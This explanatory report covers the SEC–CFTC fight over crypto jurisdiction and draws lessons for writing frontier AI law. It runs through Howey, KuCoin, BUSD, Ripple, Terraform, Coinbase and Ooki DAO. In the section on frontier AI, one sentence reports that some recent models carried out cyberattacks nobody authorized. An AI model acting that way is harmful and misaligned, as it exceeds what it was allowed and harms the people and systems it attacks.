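# What the Fight over Crypto Jurisdiction Teaches about Assigning Authority over Frontier AI

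## The agencies, laws and terms involved

Two federal agencies regulate most investment markets in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities, such as stocks and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and similar contracts, whose value follows the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. Congress wrote both agencies' basic statutes long before cryptocurrency existed, and for about a decade the agencies, the crypto companies and the courts have disputed who has authority over it. Congress has tried to divide that authority between the two agencies but has so far failed. The main bill, the Clarity Act, lost a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), and was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes'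 *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

Members of Congress are also writing bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These bills must settle which models and companies they cover and which agency will supervise them. Crypto is a recent, well-documented example of a new industry that grew while similar questions were unsettled. People disagree about whether unclear law caused crypto's problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency* (2026) notes that some people find it unclear how existing law applies to crypto, while others think the old statutes could accommodate the technology.

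### What the SEC and the CFTC do

The SEC mainly enforces the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under the 1933 Act, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, unless an exemption applies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statement describes the company's business and property, the security on offer and the managers, and includes independently verified financial statements. The law requires this disclosure because shareholders hand their money to managers who know more than they do and may want different things. The 1934 Act regulates the firms that stand between buyers and sellers. Brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies (which settle trades) must register with the SEC and accept its supervision.

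The CFTC is younger and far smaller than the SEC. Congress created it in 1974 to administer the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. It mainly regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. A flour mill, for example, can buy a futures contract that fixes today the price it will pay for wheat in March. The CFTC supervises the exchange that lists the contract and the brokers who handle it, and requires the brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own. Disclosure matters much less in derivatives law than in securities law, partly because one bushel of wheat is much like another and no company issued it.

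The wheat itself is sold in a spot market, where the buyer pays and takes delivery at once. The CFTC has little power over that market. It can issue subpoenas and sue over fraud or manipulation. But it cannot make sellers disclose anything about a spot sale or force spot trading onto a regulated market, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Cryptocurrency in Small Bytes* (2018). The SEC, which regulates the sale of the security itself, has no such limit.

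Much of the crypto dispute is about whether a token is a security. If it is, its seller must register the offering or find an exemption, and the platforms that trade it must register too. If it is a commodity and not a security, the CFTC can take action against fraud after it occurs, but neither the CFTC nor the SEC supervises the platform beforehand.

### Tokens, exchanges and stablecoins

A crypto token is an entry in a digital ledger, usually a blockchain, that many computers keep jointly, so no bank or other central record-keeper has to confirm who owns what. A programmer or group of programmers using a pseudonym introduced Bitcoin, the largest token by market value, in 2008. New bitcoins go to people whose computers are first to solve cryptographic puzzles. No company sells them or promises to make them more valuable, so the SEC has never treated Bitcoin as a security, as the Congressional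 Research Service explains in *SEC Issues Crypto Guidance as Congress Considers Market-Structure Legislation* (2026).

Many other tokens began with an initial coin offering, in which an identifiable group sold them to raise money for a network it had yet to build. Buyers would be able to use the tokens on that network once it was running. The sellers often published a "white paper" describing how they would raise the token's value and what profits might follow. Such a sale looks much more like a company selling shares. Under the *Howey* test, courts treat it as a sale of securities if buyers put money into a common enterprise expecting profits from the efforts of others.

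Tokens that fall outside the securities laws often count as commodities, because Congress defined that word broadly. The definition in the Commodity Exchange Act starts with wheat, cotton, rice and corn and ends with all other goods, services, rights and interests in which people trade futures now or may later. In September 2015 the CFTC argued in an enforcement action that Bitcoin fits this definition. A federal district court agreed in 2018 that the definition covers virtual currencies.

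A crypto exchange is a platform where people buy and sell tokens. It resembles a stock exchange, but it often takes customers' orders, matches them, and holds customers' tokens, which are jobs that separate firms do in the stock market. A customer who leaves tokens on the platform depends on the company's honesty and solvency, much as a bank depositor would without deposit insurance.

Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers try to keep their value fixed, typically at one US dollar. Many issuers hold reserves in dollars and similar safe assets and promise to redeem each coin for a set amount. Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, payment stablecoins from permitted issuers are not securities, and banking regulators supervise the issuers. The act does not cover the rest of the crypto market, which is large. According to the Congressional Research Service, all digital assets together were worth about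 $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025 and around $2.5 trillion in March 2026, with Bitcoin and Ether, the second-largest token, making up roughly 70 percent.

Crypto firms face other regulators besides the SEC and the CFTC. Many must register with the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which administers the laws against money laundering, and most states require a registration of their own. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the White House Crypto Report*, the White House called the SEC and the CFTC the "primary federal regulators" of secondary markets in digital assets, where people resell tokens. In early 2018, SEC chairman Jay Clayton and CFTC chairman Christopher Giancarlo told the Senate Banking Committee that they each wanted to work with the other agency and with Congress to define jurisdiction more clearly. Crowell & Moring add that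 both also asked for more money and authority.

### How a US agency gets and uses its power

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. Lawyers call this grant of power delegation. An agency cannot regulate a problem unless a statute authorizes it to, however serious the problem is and even if nobody else is dealing with it. The Constitution limits delegation by requiring Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has applied that limit leniently since the 1930s.

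An agency can then use its power in two main ways, rulemaking and enforcement. To make a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments. This commonly takes a year or more, and the rule binds everyone it covers. To enforce existing law, the agency accuses a particular company of breaking it, either in federal court or, for some claims, before the agency's own judges. A judgment or settlement directly binds only the parties, but other companies study it for what it implies about them.

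Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they read the law without adding to it. The SEC published guidance on crypto on March 17, 2026, and the CFTC joined in, promising that its staff would administer the Commodity Exchange Act consistently with the SEC's reading. Such guidance can help a company predict what the agency will do, but it does not bind a court.

Courts ultimately decide whether an agency has stayed within its statute. A company can raise the issue as a defense when the agency sues it, or challenge a rule directly. A judge will set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped the required procedure or failed to give a reasoned explanation.

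In June 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* reduced the weight judges give to an agency's view of its own powers. For forty years, under a precedent known as *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* arose from a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the government-approved observers they carried, although the statute did not plainly authorize the charge for that fishery. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in deciding the case. Judges must now interpret unclear statutes themselves. They may find the agency's reasoning persuasive, but they no longer defer to it merely because the text is ambiguous.

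Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, provided the statute says so. If a statute told the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" by rule, a court would check that the department had stayed within that instruction and reasoned sensibly. If the statute used the phrase without defining it or assigning that task, judges would decide what it meant. An earlier decision, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), also limited agencies by requiring clear authorization from Congress before they may claim power over a question of vast economic and political significance. Together the two rulings make it risky for any agency to regulate frontier AI by stretching an old statute, and they make vague drafting in a new one riskier too.

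### Frontier AI and the state of federal law

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so those of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to analyzing a contract. The models of late 2026 solve complicated, multi-step problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

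"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so many laws define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. In training, a developer uses large quantities of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. A common compute threshold is 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros. Training on that scale is so expensive that few companies attempt it. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 proposed auditing frontier developers twice a year, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named four that would face these audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and several Chinese companies also train large general-purpose models.

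No comprehensive federal statute governed these companies' frontier models in early December 2026. General laws apply to the companies, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue one that deceives its customers. States have also passed laws, while Congress had produced a growing number of proposals. The June draft, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would have displaced some state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

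As of mid-September, House leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quoted Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, calling on AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

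The November elections changed the prospects for federal AI regulation but had little effect on the law itself. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to set up guardrails quickly once they do. One of them, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, wrote in a letter of November 19 that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan of regulation from the new majority leader's first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In early December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard only as something the elections "could bring".

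The federal office that works most directly on frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, but has no power to license or fine them.

### Timeline

| Date | Crypto | AI |
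|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A pseudonymous programmer or group creates Bitcoin. | |
| 2015 | September: the CFTC treats Bitcoin as a commodity in an enforcement action. | December: OpenAI's founders announce the organization. |
| 2018 | June: William Hinman, a senior SEC official, gives his view that Ether is not a security. | June: OpenAI publishes its first GPT language model. |
| 2022 | November: the crypto exchange FTX files for bankruptcy. | November: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
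| 2023 | June: the SEC sues the exchanges Binance and Coinbase. | October: President Biden orders developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. |
| 2024 | June: the Supreme Court decides *Loper Bright*, which affects every federal agency. | September: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on frontier model safety. |
| 2025 | July: the GENIUS Act becomes law, and the House passes the Clarity Act. | January: President Trump revokes the Biden order. June: CAISI takes its present name. |
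| March–July 2026 | March 17: the SEC issues crypto guidance, and the CFTC joins it. | June 4: Obernolte and Trahan's draft becomes public. July: the FRONTIER Act is before the House. |
| September 2026 | September 15: the Clarity Act fails a procedural vote in the Senate. | September 15: Speaker Johnson calls on AI companies to regulate themselves. |
| October–November 2026 | October: the Clarity Act is still pending. | November: Democrats win control of both chambers of the next Congress. |

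Which causes of the crypto dispute could recur in AI law?

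## How one crypto token could fall under two laws

The crypto dispute arises partly from the wording of two old statutes. Whether something is a security depends largely on how it is sold, whereas whether it is a commodity depends on what kind of thing it is, and almost every kind qualifies. Congress did not write the definitions to exclude each other, so a token can meet both, and the SEC and the CFTC can each reasonably claim authority over it.

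### The definition of a security

In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress defined "security" with a long list. Most items are familiar, such as notes, stocks and bonds, but the list also includes the "investment contract", a term Congress took from state law and did not define. Most of the argument over tokens has been about that term.

Its meaning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), a case about orange groves. The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Florida, kept half and sold the rest to the public, usually a few acres or less at a time. Most buyers lived outside the state and knew little about growing fruit. Many were guests at the company's hotel beside the groves, where staff pitched the groves to anyone interested. A sister company offered to tend the trees for ten years, pool all the fruit and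 pay each owner a share of the profit. The sellers told buyers to expect about 10 percent a year. Buyers could hire someone else, but 85 percent of the acreage sold in the three years to May 1943 came with the sister company's contract.

Two lower courts treated the deal as an ordinary sale of land with a management agreement attached, but the Supreme Court ruled that it was an investment contract because it had all four elements of what is now the *Howey* test: an investment of money, a common enterprise, an expectation of profits, and profits that would come "solely" from the efforts of others.

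The security was the whole arrangement under which the companies sold the land and trees, not the land or the trees themselves. A farmer who bought an identical strip from a neighbor to work it personally would simply have bought land.

In crypto cases the token takes the place of the land. Jason Halperin and Edmund Daley, two lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal in December 2022, described the SEC's argument in *SEC v. Wahi*, an insider-trading case against a former Coinbase employee. They noted that the SEC called nine of the 25 tokens in the case securities. The SEC pointed out that development teams had sold the tokens to fund their projects and kept some for themselves, that the projects' success depended on the teams' work, and that the teams often predicted on social media that the price would rise. The Justice Department prosecuted the same scheme as wire fraud, so it did not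 have to classify any of the tokens.

### The definition of a commodity

The Commodity Exchange Act also has a list, but it ends so broadly that the specific items hardly matter. Frozen concentrated orange juice is on it, so the juice from Howey's trees is a commodity by name. Almost any other product would qualify too, because the text published by Justia also covers "all other goods and articles, except onions", as well as services, rights and interests. Congress had to name onions to keep them out, and the current version also excludes movie box-office receipts by name, according to PolicyRisk.

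This definition does not depend on the buyer's motives or the seller's promises, so a token is a commodity whether someone buys it to get rich or to pay for a service. The definition also has no general exception for securities. If a company sells tokens the way Howey sold groves, the sale can be an investment contract while the token is a commodity.

### One token from first sale to independent network

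Suppose a company wants to build a network on which people rent out spare hard drive space in exchange for a new token. Before the network exists, the company creates a billion tokens, keeps 300 million and sells 400 million to the public at ten cents each, raising $40 million to hire programmers. In its white paper, the company predicts that the token will gain value as the network grows.

All four *Howey* elements are present. Buyers put in money, and their fortunes depend on the same project as the company's. They have reason to expect profits, and the token is worthless without the programmers' work. The SEC can therefore require the company to register the sale or find an exemption. The company cannot avoid this by arguing that buyers will one day spend the tokens on storage. A company called Munchee tried a similar defense in 2017, and the SEC rejected it, partly because Munchee had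 marketed its tokens as investments and largely bypassed the actual users of its product, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2018). The CFTC also has a claim if the storage company lies to buyers, because it can argue that the company committed fraud in the sale of a commodity.

A year later the network partly works, and the token trades on an exchange. A buyer there pays a stranger, and the company receives nothing. The SEC argued in cases such as *Wahi* that this buyer can still be investing in the company's enterprise, because the price depends on the team's work and promises. If so, the exchange must register with the SEC. Otherwise, the exchange is selling a commodity on the spot market, where the CFTC can sue over fraud but cannot supervise. In June 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim over resales of BNB, the exchange Binance's own token (Qureshi, *Crypto Celebrates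 Court Dismissing SEC Claims That Secondary BNB Sales Aren't Securities*). Other judges have let similar claims go ahead.

The answer to the same question also determines who regulates many derivatives on the token. Suppose the exchange offers swaps, contracts whose payments depend on the token's price. The law firm Proskauer explains that the SEC has jurisdiction over a swap on a single company's stock, and that the two agencies share jurisdiction over "mixed swaps", which meet both agencies' definitions. The CFTC regulates most other swaps. The exchange therefore needs to know how the law classifies the token before it knows which agency to apply to for a license.

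Five years later, the company has sold its tokens and closed. Volunteers maintain the software, thousands of unconnected people supply the storage, and most buyers want the token to pay for storage. Buyers no longer rely on the efforts of any particular person or group, so an ordinary sale does not meet the *Howey* test. The CFTC's claim has not changed. The SEC could regain a claim if a business built a new investment scheme around the token, for instance by pooling customers' tokens and advertising a yearly return.

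No event marks when the token stopped being part of a securities transaction. The founders may have left in March and sold their last tokens in September. Neither the exchange nor someone who bought in June had an official register to check whether it still was.

### Bitcoin, ether and the agencies' claims

The CFTC claimed authority over Bitcoin in September 2015 through a settlement with Coinflip, a San Francisco company whose website matched buyers and sellers of Bitcoin options and had about 400 users. In its order, *In the Matter of Coinflip, Inc., d/b/a Derivabit, and Francisco Riordan*, the CFTC argued in three sentences that Bitcoin is a commodity. It quoted the statute's words on services, rights and interests, observed that the definition is broad, and concluded that "Bitcoin and other virtual currencies" fall within it. It did not explain whether Bitcoin is a service, a right or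 an interest, or why the conclusion should extend to tokens not involved in the case. The law firm Goodwin noted the missing analysis at the time in *CFTC Takes First Action Against Virtual Currency Options Trading Platform* (2015).

The conclusion was probably right, given how broad the statute is. But Coinflip settled without admitting or denying the findings, so nobody contested them before a judge. The order also contains no discussion of whether a virtual currency might be a security as well.

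William Hinman, who directed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, took up that question in a speech on June 14, 2018. He said that "current offers and sales of Ether", the token of the Ethereum network, "are not securities transactions", as the law firm Perkins Coie reported. He expressly set aside the fundraising that accompanied ether's creation, according to an article on JD Supra, so he did not clear the original sale. Nor did he rule out future securities transactions involving ether. He said that whether something is a security "is not static and does not strictly inhere ...", as quoted by The D&O Diary (2018).

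Hinman supported this with a 1985 case about bank certificates of deposit. These are not normally securities, but the brokerage Merrill Lynch had sold them with a promise of a market where customers could resell them, and the court applied the securities laws to the package. Hinman reasoned that a token could change status in the same way, and that the disclosure rules have less purpose once buyers no longer expect a particular group to do the essential managerial work.

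Hinman proposed thirteen sets of questions for judging whether that point had come. Some concern the promoter, such as whether it still holds a stake and whether it raised more money than it needed to build the network. Others concern the token's design, such as whether people can buy it in amounts that match what they would use. The questions are sensible, but he did not say how much weight each should carry, and Latham & Watkins advised clients to keep assuming that token sales were securities transactions. The speech was also not binding. Debevoise's *The Director Talks Crypto and The Sun Shines (a Little)* (2018) notes that it came with the usual disclaimer that the views were Hinman's own and not the Commission's.

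Four years later, on September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to "proof of stake", a method in which holders pledge their tokens to help verify transactions and earn rewards. The same day, SEC chairman Gary Gensler reportedly said that tokens which holders can stake might be securities under the *Howey* test. In October, CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam said that he had suggested ether was a commodity but that Gensler "thinks otherwise", then added that Gensler had not firmly declared it a commodity or a security. The law had not changed since Hinman's speech, and the SEC had never formally adopted or withdrawn his view.

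### KuCoin and BUSD

People often cite two disputes as proof that regulators contradicted each other. The filings and settlements show something slightly different.

In March 2023 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued KuCoin, an exchange headquartered in the Seychelles, for doing business in New York without registering. She alleged that ether was a security. *NYAG Files Action Against Crypto Trading Platform* (Drylewski, Levi et al., 2023) says no US regulator had clearly taken that position before. The day before James sued, Behnam had told a Senate committee that ether was a commodity. He said the CFTC would not have let an exchange list ether futures "if we did not feel strongly that it was a commodity asset" (quoted in Blockworks, *New York AG Alleges ETH is a Security in KuCoin Lawsuit*).

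James also alleged that ether was a commodity, but she alleged that it was a security too, and made the same claim about two other tokens, Luna and TerraUSD (Powell, 2023, *New York AG sues to block KuCoin crypto trading platform*). She argued that KuCoin should have registered with the state as both a securities broker and a commodities broker. Her claim that ether was a security conflicted with Hinman's view. She argued that Ethereum's co-creator Vitalik Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation still had great influence over the network and had helped bring about its switch to proof of stake. She also relied on a 1936 New York decision that treats any instrument used to finance an enterprise and "designed for investment" as a security. Unlike *Howey*, that test does not mention the efforts of others, so a token could be a security under the New York test but not under *Howey*.

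No court decided who was right. KuCoin settled in December 2023, paying the state $5.3 million and agreeing to return about $16.8 million to its New York customers. It admitted offering "securities and commodities, including but not limited to" ether and the two other tokens. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) pointed out that this wording leaves unclear whether ether is a security or a commodity.

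The CFTC brought its own case against KuCoin in March 2024, treating ether as a commodity and accusing the exchange of offering derivatives to Americans without registering. The agency alleged that KuCoin's operator had let about 1.54 million US users onto the platform. Orrick's *CFTC obtains $500K penalty against digital asset exchange operator* (2026) reports that this case also ended by agreement, with a $500,000 penalty in March 2026. CFTC commissioner Pham (2024) had objected to a different part of the complaint in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding KuCoin Complaint*, writing that the agency appeared to treat investors' shares in a fund as leveraged trading. She thought such shares would typically be securities and warned that the CFTC might be intruding on the SEC's authority.

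BUSD comes closer to a real contradiction, because two federal agencies made claims about it against the same company, Binance. BUSD was a stablecoin worth one dollar, which the New York company Paxos launched with Binance in 2019. In March 2023 the CFTC sued Binance and listed BUSD among the commodities traded on its platform. In June the SEC (2023) also sued Binance, alleging, among other things, that it had offered and sold BUSD as an unregistered security.

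The SEC argued that people could expect a profit from BUSD, even though the coin always costs a dollar, because the reserves behind it earned money for Binance and Paxos, and Binance's users received part of that money as a yield (Fortune, 2024). The SEC therefore relied on the coin together with a program for earning money from it, while the CFTC needed only the coin. Both agencies could have been right under *Howey*, since the land in that case was still land after the Court found an investment contract.

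In June 2024 Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the SEC's BUSD claim because the agency had blurred this distinction. The SEC had suggested that a token was "the embodiment of the investment contract", which she thought muddied the issue, since the token was only the contract's subject. The law firm Goodwin (2024) read the decision to mean that a fully backed coin, redeemable one for one, is not an investment contract in itself. The SEC dropped its whole case against Binance in May 2025, more than two years after its staff first warned Paxos, in February 2023, that it considered BUSD a security.

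### Whether the definitions were too broad

There is a good argument for open-ended definitions rather than an exact list of what the law covers. Howey's buyers received deeds to real land. If the statute had covered only stocks, bonds and notes, the company could have raised money from the public without disclosing anything, and other promoters would have copied it. The Supreme Court wanted a test that could adapt to "the countless and variable schemes" of people seeking other people's money. It used the same reasoning in *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), which concerned a scheme that promised investors a fixed return. A lower court had thought that a return guaranteed by contract could not come from the efforts of others, but the justices held that such a scheme can still be an investment contract.

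The argument also applies to commodities. If the Commodity Exchange Act had covered only farm products, nobody could have required Coinflip to register its options platform until Congress amended the Act.

A broad definition of a security can cover harmless transactions. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *Howey*, saw nothing in the Securities Act to suggest that Congress meant to catch "every innocent transaction" merely because someone could abuse a similar one. The majority held that even a good-faith mistake about the law does not excuse a failure to register. A token seller in 2018 therefore had to work through thirteen sets of questions, with no guidance on how to weigh them, and could be liable for an honest mistake.

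Still, Congress could have kept both definitions broad and avoided much of the conflict. Three more specific faults caused most of it. The first is that the securities test depends on facts that change. Howey's company sold a strip of land once, with a ten-year contract, so a court could look at one sale and classify it. People resell a token thousands of times a day while its founders come and go, so a classification that is right for one sale may be wrong for another a year later. The Clarity Act would replace the test for many tokens.

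Congress also provided no procedure for classifying an asset, so a company that wanted a binding answer usually had to wait for somebody to sue. Frankfurter noticed this gap in 1946. He wrote that if Congress had authorized the SEC to decide what counts as an investment contract, courts would have had to accept its finding unless it was wholly unsupported. Since Congress had not, judges had to decide for themselves. Hinman offered to have his staff give more formal guidance on particular tokens, but that guidance would not have bound a court, the CFTC or Letitia James. The CFTC announced its classifications in speeches and court filings. An article on JD Supra describes a complaint in which the agency started from a definition of "digital asset" that covers almost anything people can store, send electronically and own or use. It then put Bitcoin, ether, litecoin and two stablecoins in that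 category and called them commodities.

Finally, Congress wrote no rule for a token that is a commodity in itself and also the subject of an investment contract. It had written one for swaps, where an instrument that meets both agencies' definitions falls under both by design. Crowell & Moring observed in 2018 that virtual currencies "fall by definition under the jurisdiction of multiple regulators". More precise definitions would have reduced the number of doubtful cases, but an asset that clearly met both would still have had two regulators and no rule about which should lead. A frontier AI bill that gives two agencies overlapping subjects would have the same problem.

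## Lawsuits in place of rules

The SEC mostly sued or settled with individual companies instead of proposing rules on when a token sale involves a security and how a crypto exchange should register. Everyone else had to infer the law from the results. Critics call this "regulation by enforcement". Agencies may lawfully regulate this way, and the SEC won most of the early cases that reached a ruling. But when it abandoned its main suits in 2025, no federal appeals court had settled whether people who trade tokens on an exchange are trading securities.

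### The DAO Report and the first settlements

The SEC's earliest crypto cases were mostly frauds that happened to involve Bitcoin, as Judge Thomas Ambro recounted in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). The agency took up the question of whether tokens themselves were securities on July 25, 2017, in an investigative report on The DAO, a sort of investment fund that ran on software. People bought its tokens with ether. Holders stood to share in the fund's earnings and could propose and vote on projects for it to pay for, subject to approval by "curators" chosen by The DAO's creators. The SEC concluded that the tokens met the *Howey* test but brought no charges. The SEC (2017) said that whether other sales involved securities would depend on "the facts and circumstances, including the economic realities of the transaction".

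This was fair warning to anyone selling tokens that worked like shares, but it was less useful to a trading platform or a company whose tokens people could spend on a service. SEC staff published a longer list of factors in April 2019, but staff views do not bind the Commission.

The agency also settled with companies that had already sold tokens, on terms that varied widely. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* lists the SEC's announcements of two of these settlements. In September 2019 the blockchain company Block.one paid a $24 million penalty over a sale that had raised several billion dollars. In June 2020 the messaging company Telegram, which had fought the SEC in court and lost an early ruling, agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay $18.5 million. Another company's lawyers could learn from these cases that an unregistered sale was risky, but not whether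 it would cost their client less than one percent of the proceeds or most of them.

Companies that held out for a judgment usually lost. Until the *Ripple* ruling of July 2023, the SEC had prevailed "with few exceptions", according to the legal publisher CCH (2023). In November 2022, for example, a federal judge in New Hampshire ruled that LBRY, which ran a video-sharing network, had sold securities even though people could spend its tokens on the network. According to Halperin and Daley, the judge gave little weight to LBRY's complaint that the SEC had never warned it.

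Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, has counted the SEC's crypto actions since the first one in July 2013. The 2025 figures come from its *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*. The money includes fines and the profits, with interest, that defendants had to give up.

| Year | Actions begun | Money ordered or agreed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 29 | $70 |
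| 2019 | 19 | $161 |
| 2020 | 29 | $1,328 |
| 2021 | 20 | $807 |
| 2022 | 30 | $241 |
| 2023 | 47 | $248 |
| 2024 | 33 | $4,982 |
| 2025 | 13 | $142 |

Two settlements, with Telegram in 2020 and Terraform Labs in 2024, make up almost three quarters of the total through 2024. Jay Clayton and Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC for most of this period, oversaw 195 of the actions. In 121 of those, the SEC accused people of lying to investors, which would be illegal under almost any division of authority. The argument over unclear law is mainly about the other 74, most of which concerned a failure to register.

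### Ripple, Terraform and Coinbase

The SEC sued Ripple Labs, which sells a token called XRP, on December 22, 2020 (Barber, Cieplak and colleagues, *SEC v. Ripple*, 2023). Clayton left office the next day. The SEC accused Ripple of selling securities without registering them, but not of fraud.

On July 13, 2023, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan ruled partly for each side. She held that Ripple's direct sales of about $728 million of XRP to institutions such as hedge funds were securities transactions, because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple and would expect it to use the money to make XRP more valuable. She held that Ripple's sales to the public through exchanges were not securities transactions, because exchange software matched buyers with sellers anonymously. Reed Smith's *One small step for Ripple, one big step for crypto* quotes her finding that these buyers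 "could not have known if their payments of money went to Ripple". Torres also found no evidence that ordinary buyers could make sense of the scattered and sometimes inconsistent statements that Ripple's people had made over eight years.

Awkwardly, this ruling gave the benefit of the disclosure rules to the hedge funds but not to the public, even though Congress wrote those rules for people who know less than the seller.

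Judge Jed Rakoff, who works in the same courthouse as Torres, rejected her distinction on July 31. His case concerned Terraform Labs, whose stablecoin TerraUSD and companion token Luna had collapsed in May 2022. The SEC accused the company and its founder, Do Kwon, of a multibillion-dollar fraud, and they argued that the tokens were not securities. Rakoff wrote that "*Howey* makes no such distinction between purchasers", as quoted by JD Supra. If a company publicly promises that its work will raise a token's price, someone who buys from a stranger can rely on the promise as much as someone who buys from the company.

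The rulings differ partly because they came at different stages of litigation. Torres ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Rakoff was deciding whether to dismiss the case and had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. But the judges also disagreed about the law. District judges' rulings do not bind one another, even in the same court, so only an appeal could settle the matter. BNN Bloomberg's *Ripple Ruling on Crypto Rejected by Federal Judge in Terra Case* suggested that the confusion could help lawmakers argue for new legislation.

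A third judge in the same district, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled on Coinbase in March 2024. The SEC had accused the exchange of operating without registration. Coinbase argued that trades between its customers could not be investment contracts because a buyer got no contractual promise from the token's creator. Failla disagreed. She thought the transactions fit comfortably within the framework that courts had used for nearly eighty years. She dismissed the claim that Coinbase's wallet software made it a broker, but let the rest of the case go ahead. Judge Jackson's dismissal of the BNB resale claim three months later conflicted with Failla's ruling on customer trades.

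*Ripple* lasted another two years. In August 2024 Torres ordered the company to pay about $125 million, far below the roughly $2 billion the SEC had sought. Both sides appealed. By the spring of 2025 the SEC had new leaders. They agreed with Ripple to cut the penalty to $50 million, but Torres refused to approve the change. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, leaving her original ruling and penalty in place. The suit had begun more than four and a half years earlier. Ripple's chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, had said in May 2023 that the company would spend $200 million on its defense.

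### The CFTC's version

The CFTC also made law through lawsuits, and its most striking case was against an organization with no office or managers. The company bZeroX had built software that let people make leveraged bets on token prices. In August 2021 its two founders handed control of the software to a "decentralized autonomous organization", later called Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote on how to run it. The founders told users that the transfer would help protect the project from regulators.

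In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO itself for running an unregistered trading platform. The agency argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a legal category for informal groups, and that its members were the token holders who had voted. On this theory, someone could become liable for the platform by voting on a proposal. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that the agency was setting a new policy on liability without asking for public comment.

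The CFTC served the lawsuit by posting it in the DAO's help chat box and online forum. Nobody appeared for the defense, and in June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down the website. The case established that founders cannot easily escape the law by giving control to a crowd, which seems right. But as with Coinflip in 2015, the CFTC got a ruling of wide importance against a defendant that never contested its argument.

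### Coinbase's request for rules

In July 2022, almost a year before the SEC sued it, Coinbase formally asked the agency to write rules for digital assets. It argued that existing rules were sometimes impossible to follow. Issuers must disclose their finances and managers, for example, but a network run by scattered volunteers may have nobody to file the documents. Brokers must keep physical possession or control of customers' securities, but SEC staff generally did not accept holding a token's private key, the secret code needed to transfer it, as sufficient. Coinbase also said that a registered exchange could list only registered securities, though it considered most tokens commodities.

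After waiting nine months for an answer to its request for rules, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit federal appeals court to order the SEC to respond. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, while the request was still pending. As evidence that the company knew the law, the SEC cited the questionnaire Coinbase used to screen tokens against the *Howey* test. In December 2023, the SEC denied the request in one paragraph, saying that it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, had other priorities, and might learn something from work already under way.

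On January 13, 2025, the Third Circuit ruled that this explanation was inadequate. Ambro, writing for the court, called the SEC's answer on workability "vacuous". Any of the agency's three reasons might have been enough if it had been explained, but he could not tell how the agency had reached them. He still refused to order the SEC to write rules. He noted that agencies may generally choose between making rules and bringing cases, and that the National Labor Relations Board has made almost all of its law through cases. A company that thinks it had no warning can raise that as a defense when the agency sues.

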